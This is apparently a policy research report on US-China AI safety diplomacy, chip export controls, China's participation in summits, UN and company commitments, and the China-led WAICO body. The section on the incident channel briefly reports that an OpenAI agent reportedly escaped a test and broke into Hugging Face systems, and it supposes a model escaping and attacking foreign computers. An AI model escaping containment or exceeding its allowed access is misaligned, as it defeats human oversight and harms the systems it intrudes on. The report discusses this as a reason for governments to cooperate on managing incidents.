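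The leaders reportedly did not discuss chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to "Beijing's reduced urgency" about getting the controls eased, as China works towards making its own chips. Two years earlier in Geneva, the controls had been China's main complaint. Beijing may have been saving the subject for lower-level trade talks, but it did not make relief from the controls a condition of talking about safety.

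Progress was slow over the summer. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two countries had signed nothing on AI by mid-September. Xiao complained that Beijing had not published an agenda, which left the Americans to propose most of the topics. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials were recommending the talks as a source of insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. This is a respectable motive for Washington to attend, but it gives Beijing good reason to be careful about what it says there.

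Official talks resumed in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry and the US National Security Council had led the Geneva talks. This time AI was part of a negotiation about tariffs and investment, and the commerce ministry also speaks for China against American export controls. This arrangement does not suit people who want to keep AI safety separate from the dispute over chips, but it produced more than the Geneva talks had.

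At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China promised it "in November 2026". The White House also called the forum a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, though the two sides also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces.

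### What the incident channel is for

The channel is meant to let one government warn the other quickly when something goes badly wrong with an AI system. If an American model escaped from a test and began breaking into Chinese computers, for example, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack and retaliate unless it had been warned. Xiao cites a milder real case, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An openly available model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai helped contain it.

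The channel is still mostly an intention. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

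Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle such details in November. Yuyuan Tantian, the account that had warned that safety talks could become a tool of containment, was more hopeful by October. A person involved in the negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would discuss specifics in the next round. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue") suggests first agreeing on what counts as a major risk, then setting rules on which incidents governments must report, how soon, and what happens if they don't. It also calls for full Chinese participation and for more countries to have a say. Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, and neither he nor Yuyuan Tantian listed chip controls.

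### Shenzhen and the missing November round

On 3 September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But on 16 November, with the next round due that month, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on renting advanced compute to Chinese companies. Trump was already on his way to China, as AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) noted. The rule is dated 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Washington then put Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and other Southeast Asian firms on its export blacklist, according to a 24 November headline in Caixin, a Chinese business publication.

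Washington probably did not time the rule to upset the talks. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which draws on CNN, describes an administration divided over foreign chip sales and under pressure from a scandal that had brought down Nvidia's chief executive and drawn attention to Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Earlier in November, Bessent, who was in charge of the AI dialogue, had challenged Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary in charge of the chip rules, in the White House Situation Room. Beijing still has to deal with the resulting policy, whatever the reasons for it.

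Beijing condemned the rule but went ahead with the meeting. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In their meeting, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents the two positions as a clear contrast. If denying China compute were the main obstacle to cooperation, one would expect Xi to be the reluctant one. But his appeal committed him to very little, and it may have been easier to make because Trump was unlikely to take it up.

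Officials had spent October discussing whether the Shenzhen meeting could produce cooperation on AI, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no agreement on AI. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported one in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but did not say what the guardrails were. Given Trump's remarks about regulation, that report needs better support before anyone relies on it.

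It is also unclear whether the November round took place, and no result is known. According to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, Bessent said around 10 November that work on the round had begun. A week later, neither government had announced a date. In a Caixin opinion article of 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the round as set for that month and hoped that a later one would address what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

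If Beijing called off the round because of the rule, that would be the best evidence so far that denying compute access blocks safety talks. A round held within days of the rule would be strong evidence against that. A delay would mean less, because the timing was already vague before the rule appeared. On 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

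### "Chips for safety"

Under a "chips for safety" deal, as Singer defines it, the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips in exchange for China committing to stronger safety measures. He writes that the idea was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. He supports talks without such a deal, largely because he thinks China now has its own reasons to take extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has built its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. Singer wants narrow talks about how to test models, with limits on what each side reveals, and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

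Enforcement is another difficulty, because China could keep the chips and break its promises, or Washington could accept China's concessions and later cut off the supply. Rented compute suits such a deal better because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. The November rule requires licences for large rentals, and Washington could in principle attach safety conditions to those licences, although it has not offered to.

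Mallaby is the clearest defender of such a trade, which he thinks Washington should consider. But what he would offer may have lost some of its value to Beijing, because the Chinese government was limiting imports of H200s in November, even if Chinese companies badly wanted them. Beijing has not publicly proposed the trade either.

### What the talks show about the controls

| Time and place | American chip policy | Result on AI |
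|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Controls of 2022 and 2023 in force | Exchange of views |
| November 2024, Lima | Controls still in force | Statement on nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | H20 sales stopped in April, allowed again in the summer | No official AI talks |
| May 2026, Beijing | Case-by-case review of H200 sales since January | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| September 2026, Washington | H200 sales to approved buyers, renting abroad still legal | Dialogue and incident channel |
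| November 2026, Shenzhen | New limits on renting abroad | No AI agreement in the Chinese account |

China has been willing to cooperate on AI safety, at least in this modest way, while the United States withholds chips. Beijing is also willing to break off talks over other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control consultations with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It is not known to have suspended talks in protest at the chip restrictions, although it has had many occasions to do so.

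A milder claim, that denying China compute makes cooperation slower and less substantial, is harder to dismiss. The fullest agreement came in September 2026, after Washington relaxed its policy on the H200. The Shenzhen meeting, held after Washington tightened the rules again, produced less. But the nuclear statement dates from a period when Washington had only tightened its rules, and the return of the H20 in 2025 did not revive the talks. With so few meetings to compare, the pattern could easily be chance.

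Other causes explain the timing at least as well. The change of administration helps explain the gap, and the new models' hacking abilities help explain why it ended. Bessent cited those models as a concern in the interview where he announced the talks. If he was being candid, future rounds should depend more on alarming models and incidents than on chip licences. The wider improvement in relations between the two countries also helped. A Chinese spokesman called the AI dialogue "integral" to a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and in both May and September the dialogue was part of a package that included trade.

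The controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to become self-sufficient. If MLex is right, China now needs American chips less, and so the subject took up less of the talks. Denying China chips might then do less harm to cooperation over time, but it would also give Washington less to bargain with. China's laboratories still depend on rented American chips, however, so the November rule could revive the old complaint.

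The talks would probably have produced little even without chip controls, because Trump is wary of regulation and Beijing wants the United Nations in charge. More importantly, the talks have not yet tested whether denying China compute makes it less willing to cooperate. That reluctance should be strongest for demanding commitments, and neither government is known to have asked the other for one.

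## China's record in AI safety agreements since the chip controls

China has had many more chances to join AI agreements at summits and the United Nations than in talks with Washington, so its record there is a better guide to whether it became less willing to take part as the chip controls tightened. China has signed three of the four AI summit declarations since 2023 and backed the main UN measures on civilian AI. It has turned down several texts on military AI and does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. Since early 2025, though, the United States has refused more of these agreements than China has.

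### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls. China sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, despite fierce opposition to its attendance, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, but did not commit to any particular test or limit.

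The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises, and China signed none of them. The Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the signatories as the United States, eight of its treaty allies, Singapore and the European Union. The day after the declaration, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), agreeing to define "severe risks", such as a model that can evade human oversight, and to develop guidelines for testing. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Its reasons are unclear. It may have stayed out because the ministers were partly carrying out the leaders'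 declaration, in which it had no part, because it disliked the content, or both.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and the United States reversed their earlier positions. China signed the summit's declaration along with 61 other states, while the United States and Britain refused (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Observers attributed the American refusal to the new Trump administration's dislike of regulation. China's signature is weak evidence of a commitment to safety, because the organisers had moved the summit's focus from catastrophic risks towards access, jobs and sustainability. Some groups that campaign on AI risk urged governments not to sign.

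The New Delhi declaration of February 2026, endorsed by 87 countries including China and the United States, was even easier to accept. The text published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational", but it does not use the word "safety" and mostly "takes note" of voluntary projects. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the summit week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

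### The United Nations

Beijing wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, and it has been more consistent there than Washington. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American proposal on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with Chinese support. In July it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal to help poorer countries develop AI skills and infrastructure, with American support. Both resolutions are non-binding and were adopted without a vote. The Chinese resolution also includes a call for a non-discriminatory business environment for AI, so Beijing used a shared document to object indirectly to export controls instead of refusing to take part because of them.

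In August 2025 the Assembly agreed, again without a vote, on the terms of a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports on the opportunities and risks of AI but doesn't prescribe policies, and the dialogue is a forum where governments and others can discuss them. Both deal only with civilian AI. The United States did not attend the launch of the dialogue in September, and it told the Security Council that centralised control would stifle innovation, according to Bruun and colleagues.

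The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. China and many American allies voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let countries take part on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity". That might attract a state short of chips, so in this case compute denial could make joining more appealing.

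### Military AI

China has been much more reluctant to endorse texts on military AI. The main summits on the subject are the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. According to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), China and the United States both endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first summit, in The Hague, only the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in September 2024, and neither endorsed the document from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

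China objected to the 2024 text mainly because of its language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Two months later, in Lima, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control such decisions. Beijing could evidently accept the principle, but it may have disliked the exact wording or preferred to settle nuclear questions with Washington instead of with 60 other countries. The 2026 document left out human control of nuclear weapons, and China still did not endorse it, so the nuclear wording was probably not its only concern.

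China was among the majority of countries at the REAIM 2026 Summit that did not sign its *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) on the day. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries there signed, and the declaration now lists 45. Among the states with nuclear weapons, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but India, Israel, Russia and North Korea did not.

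Votes at the United Nations in December 2025 show a similar reluctance. China abstained on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person intervening, while the United States voted against it. In separate negotiations in Geneva, both countries wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition of such weapons. Most other states feared this would create a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage objects.

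Another resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. A third resolution only arranged three days of informal discussions on military AI, and 167 countries voted for it. Five countries voted against it and five abstained, but China was in neither group. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, voted against this one because it feared "centralized control over a critical technology".

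### The network of safety institutes

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting, but China was not a member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, and the UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the same members.

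China did not yet have an official institute in November 2024, and DigiChina could not establish whether this was why China was absent. Bureaucratic delay was possible, or the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

Three months later, at the Paris summit, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Organisers listed it as the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute, and it described itself on its website as representing China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad. In its founding document, it calls for cooperation among safety institutes and for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could threaten human existence. But it cannot require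 developers to do anything, and in October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). It was set up mainly to talk to foreigners, which suggests Beijing still wanted to take part after the network had started without it.

Chinese researchers also contribute to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as a contributor. According to China Daily, it discusses China's safety framework and the promises of 17 Chinese companies. Because the report makes no rules, these researchers are participating in the science of AI safety, not its regulation.

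### What Chinese companies promised

The commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are more demanding than any summit declaration signed by governments. Signatories must publish a framework explaining how they will assess severe risks and when those risks would be intolerable. In extreme cases, they promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in MLex, 2025). Sixteen companies signed at first, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese one. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. According to Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, so a lack of invitations does not explain why so few signed.

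In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, instead signed a Chinese set of commitments from an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises these as promises to set up safety teams, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what the models can do. Singer found that some of the language was identical to the Seoul text, and thinks China often establishes a foreign idea at home before joining the international version.

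Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese commitments have a section on open-source models, but they leave out Seoul's promise to stop when risks become intolerable. Singer suggests that the government wanted to encourage AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies and saw fixed limits as too restrictive. If so, the concern was economic growth, and a country trying to catch up might resist such limits for that reason even if it could buy all the chips it wanted.

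Chinese companies appear to have complied poorly with the Seoul commitments. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was uneven. The next month, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American group concerned with AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks, though it could not tell how fully Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

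Compliance with the domestic commitments is harder to judge. Elmgren and colleagues say DeepSeek was missing from a second round in July 2025. A reader commented under their article that this round was only a work plan, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that month how they were carrying out the first round. CAICT, the state think tank behind the commitments, tests Chinese models, and in July 2025 it rated nine of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as medium risk. But it anonymises most of its published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so outsiders usually cannot tell which company has a problem.

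The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a stricter test of participation, because it helps companies comply with a binding law. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to assessing the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. By January 2026 no Chinese company had signed it. Meta had also refused, though it had no trouble buying Nvidia chips, so a developer can have reasons other than chip restrictions for not signing.

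### Rules at home that resemble foreign ones

Chinese institutions have adopted many foreign safety practices without joining the bodies that developed them. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, sorts risks into categories and recommends countermeasures at each stage of a model's life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it covers open-source models, effects on employment and catastrophic risks in more detail than the first version did. The framework is non-binding guidance.

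Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more demanding framework in July 2025. Under it, developers should set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, while one that crosses a red line should not be developed or released further. The framework binds no company, but its red-line rule is close to the promise missing from the companies' domestic commitments. The laboratory also published tests of Chinese and foreign models, using Inspect, a testing program from the UK's safety institute. China did not need to join the institutes' network to use its members' tools.

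China's binding rules go less far on extreme risks. The registration system for generative AI, which covered 302 systems by the end of 2024 (Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*), mainly addresses content. A new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*). A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of human control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Chinese regulators therefore have reasons to go slowly apart from any resentment over chips.

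### Participation after each tightening

If losing access to compute had made China less willing to join AI safety agreements, it would probably have refused more of them after each new restriction. The table lists the main agreements alongside the changes in chip policy.

| Date | Event | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | First broad chip controls | | |
| Feb 2023 | Military AI summit, The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed |
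| Oct 2023 | Controls extended to A800 and H800 | | |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on safe AI | Supported | Proposed |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Jul 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity | Proposed | Supported |
| Sep 2024 | Military AI summit, Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Nov 2024 | Safety-institute network meets | Not a member | Member |
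| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued, later dropped | | |
| Feb 2025 | Paris declaration | Signed | Did not sign |
| Apr 2025 | H20 sales stopped until summer | | |
| Aug 2025 | UN panel and dialogue set up | Accepted without a vote | Accepted without a vote |
| Dec 2025 | UN vote on autonomous weapons | Abstained | Against |
| Jan 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales | | |
| Feb 2026 | Military AI summit, A Coruña | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
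| Feb 2026 | UN vote on panel members | For | Against |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Nov 2026 | New limits on renting compute abroad | | |

China's participation did not fall in the months after controls tightened. After each of the four restrictions from 2022 to 2025, China joined the next agreement in the table, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after one of them. The 2024 agreements it did not join came seven to thirteen months after the previous tightening. It declined to endorse the A Coruña document a few weeks after Washington began relaxing its H200 policy. No agreement yet shows how the November 2026 rule affects participation.

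The 2024 absences might be a delayed reaction to the October 2023 controls, since governments can take a year to change course. But China signed again in Paris while those controls were still in force, so a lasting effect is hard to argue for. There are about a dozen agreements to compare, so one or two different decisions could change the pattern.

There is also no way to observe how China would have acted if it had kept its access to chips. The United States is a poor comparison, but its record shows that a country with plenty of chips can refuse agreements even more often than China does when its government dislikes global rules. India, which the chip controls are not aimed at, also did not endorse the A Coruña document.

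Like the nuclear statement in Lima, most of these texts would have required China to give up almost nothing. The record therefore counts against the idea that denying China compute makes it refuse shared norms altogether, but it provides little evidence about commitments that require substantial concessions, because none of these agreements included them.

### Chips, drafting or subject matter

The subject of an agreement predicts China's choices better than the state of the chip controls does. On civilian AI, China accepted every summit declaration and UN measure in the table except the Seoul ministers' statement. On military AI, it endorsed one of three summit documents and abstained on autonomous weapons. China has armed forces and nuclear weapons to protect from outside limits, whether or not it can get Nvidia's chips.

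Exclusion from drafting may explain the gap in Seoul, but it isn't enough on its own to keep China away. China signed the Bletchley Declaration even though Britain led the work on it. An invitation to attend as a government may matter more than authorship, at least for texts this general. Authorship could matter more for rules that impose significant burdens, as Cai Cuihong's objection to frameworks defined by the United States alone suggests.

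The link with compute denial is clearest in what the United States is willing to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety research can also make AI more capable. A test of whether a model can help with hacking, for example, could be used to train it to hack. Research into how models work has inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of chips. RAND therefore suggests that Washington avoid technical cooperation and discuss incident reporting and risk management instead. Preserving an American lead is thus a reason both for the chip controls and for keeping China out of some safety work. China's absence from that work does not necessarily mean it has become less willing to join.

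In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Elmgren and colleagues expect the listing to discourage scientists from talking to each other, even though it does not forbid this, because it is not always clear in AI research whether a conversation counts as a transfer of technology.

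## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai, whereas other governments drafted most of the AI agreements that China signed or refused after 2022. WAICO's main stated purpose is to help developing countries use AI. It has no evident power to make binding rules, and safety is a small part of its plans. Chinese writers often contrast it with the American export controls, but China would probably have founded something like it even without them.

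### From proposal to agreement

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for countries to work together so that AI serves everyone, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi Jinping promoted the idea that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. By 17 June 2026 the government was "stepping up preparations", according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a notice from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

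Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and several partners sent senior officials, including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

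SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists these 37 countries. Sixteen are in Asia (SESEC counts Russia there), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The larger ones include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and South Africa. None belongs to the European Union or the G7, and India is not on the list. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the group accounts for nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China alone has roughly two-fifths of the group's people.

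The latest official count is 38 members, a figure that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave on 9 November without naming the newest member, according to the financial news site Yicai (2026). He also said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and would keep working to get the organisation running. The Standing Committee of China's legislature had ratified it on 6 November. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement too. According to the state news outlet Vesti (2026), Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decision, which was published on 18 November and requires the foreign ministry to notify Beijing.

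Those are the only two known acceptances, so the agreement is probably not yet in force, and most of the 38 "founding members" have signed but still have to complete their own procedures. After the July signatures, SESEC wrote that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

### What the members have agreed to

Any state may join WAICO, which will have a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. According to SESEC, the Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. The United States could in principle attend meetings without accepting the agreement, if the Council admitted it as an observer.

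SESEC's summary doesn't cover voting or funding, both of which will affect how far China can steer the organisation. If the Council decides by consensus, a single member can block a standard China wants. If a majority is enough, China needs about 20 of 38 votes, which it could often get from these members. Funding could matter as much as voting, because a Secretariat in Shanghai that depended on Chinese contributions would have good reason to listen to Beijing under either voting rule.

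Neither SESEC nor the foreign ministry reports that the agreement gives the Organization power to make binding rules on AI, inspect members or penalise them. The Secretariat must carry out the Council's decisions, but that duty does not itself require Malaysia or Russia to regulate a developer on the Council's instruction.

WAICO could still influence its members through technical standards. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of mostly former Soviet states, lists "harmonizing technical standards" and making products work together among WAICO's main functions (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). A standard needs no legal force to affect what countries buy. If a ministry in Tanzania asks for systems that meet a WAICO standard, and Chinese models already meet it, other suppliers must adapt or lose the sale. SESEC considers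 it an open question whether the organisation will produce real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

On access to technology, the members aim for an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". The wording resembles a phrase in the China-led resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024, and China can cite it when opposing export controls. But the wording will not give members access to chips. The agreement binds only its parties, which do not include the United States, and there is no sign that the phrase obliges China to sell its own chips to other members.

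### How much of it is safety work

WAICO's aims include reducing risks and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", but safety is not among its three priorities. SESEC lists these as capacity building, matching supply with demand, and supporting the United Nations.

Capacity building means training people, exchanging policy ideas and doing joint research, so that developing countries share in the benefits of AI. Matching supply with demand means connecting countries that want to apply AI in an industry with firms or institutes that can help them, partly through open-source projects. Support for the United Nations means helping carry out the Sustainable Development Goals and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

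None of this requires anyone to test models for dangerous abilities, report incidents or limit what developers build, but some of it could still make everyday uses of AI safer. A health official who learns to check a diagnostic model before hospitals use it may prevent many mistakes. Most of WAICO's members probably need that kind of help more than a test for models that can escape human control.

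A Chinese research institute, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, describes a more ambitious organisation. According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a note from the Beijing consultancy China Policy, the institute says that WAICO will coordinate rules on classifying the risks of large models and making algorithms transparent, and that members will work together to detect deepfakes and respond to cross-border AI attacks. This would be proper safety work, but neither the foreign ministry's account of the agreement nor SESEC's includes these functions, so they look more like hopes than plans.

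Even if WAICO did all of this, its membership would leave it badly placed to limit the most dangerous AI. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and China is the only one whose laboratories come close to the frontier. A WAICO limit on training large models would restrain almost nobody except Chinese companies, which Beijing can already restrain by itself. In the earlier model of a state's decision to join, the extra safety from membership (S) is therefore small for China, while the value of a voice in the rules (V) is large because China proposed the organisation and hosts it.

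WAICO is therefore only a partial substitute for a regime that includes the United States. It gives China a body it can lead and use to promote standards, which makes it easier to stay out of Western-led bodies. But it cannot warn Beijing about an accident in a Californian laboratory or persuade an American company to hold back. If Chinese leaders worry about these risks, they still need a deal with Washington. They agreed to the dialogue and incident channel two months after the signing in Shanghai.

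WAICO could do more about the misuse of downloadable Chinese models, which criminals can use even in countries with no AI industry. A shared system for tracing attacks made with these models across nearly 40 countries would be useful even without American members.

### What it can offer in chips and computing power

For a government with few AI specialists or data centres, practical help is the more obvious reason to join. The clearest offer so far is 5,000 training places for developing countries. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Xiao Qian's centre at Tsinghua University, lists them among the results of the July conference. If all the places went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 135.

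Computing power is much less certain. The Zhongjiao institute mentions a dedicated fund that would pay for training and computing infrastructure in poorer countries, but the fund is again absent from the official descriptions. China would also find it hard to supply the chips. Its processors are weaker than Nvidia's and already scarce at home, so any it sent to Zambia or Cambodia would be unavailable to Alibaba or Moonshot.

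China can supply models more easily. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are free to download. The Zhongjiao institute calls this non-discriminatory sharing and contrasts it with American openness, which it considers conditional. The contrast is somewhat unfair, since American companies also publish models that anyone can download. A country can also download Qwen without joining WAICO, so in the terms of the model, the difference between access inside and outside the organization is currently about zero.

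Matching supply and demand could change that. If Chinese cloud companies offered members discounted use of their data centres, membership would have material value. It would also tie members more closely to Chinese suppliers, which is presumably part of the attraction for Beijing. SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

WAICO does not appear to require its members to give up anything, unlike the nuclear bargain that Mallaby takes as his model. This makes the organisation easy to join, so its 38 signatures are little evidence of whether the signatories would accept limits on AI.

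### Whether it competes with other bodies

WAICO is a parallel institution. SESEC calls it a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies that works under OECD principles and does not include China. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative governance system "rather than accepting existing rules". In *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the business news site PYMNTS similarly sees Beijing institutionalising its influence over the rules for new technologies. In *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, the Indian magazine Outlook Business had already called the proposal a counterweight to Western rule-making.

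The overlap in membership suggests that countries do not have to choose between the organisation and the existing bodies. If they did, it would be more of a rival to those bodies.

| Western-led text or body | Countries on SESEC's list that signed or belong |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Indonesia, Kenya |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Kenya |
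| Global Partnership on AI | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia |

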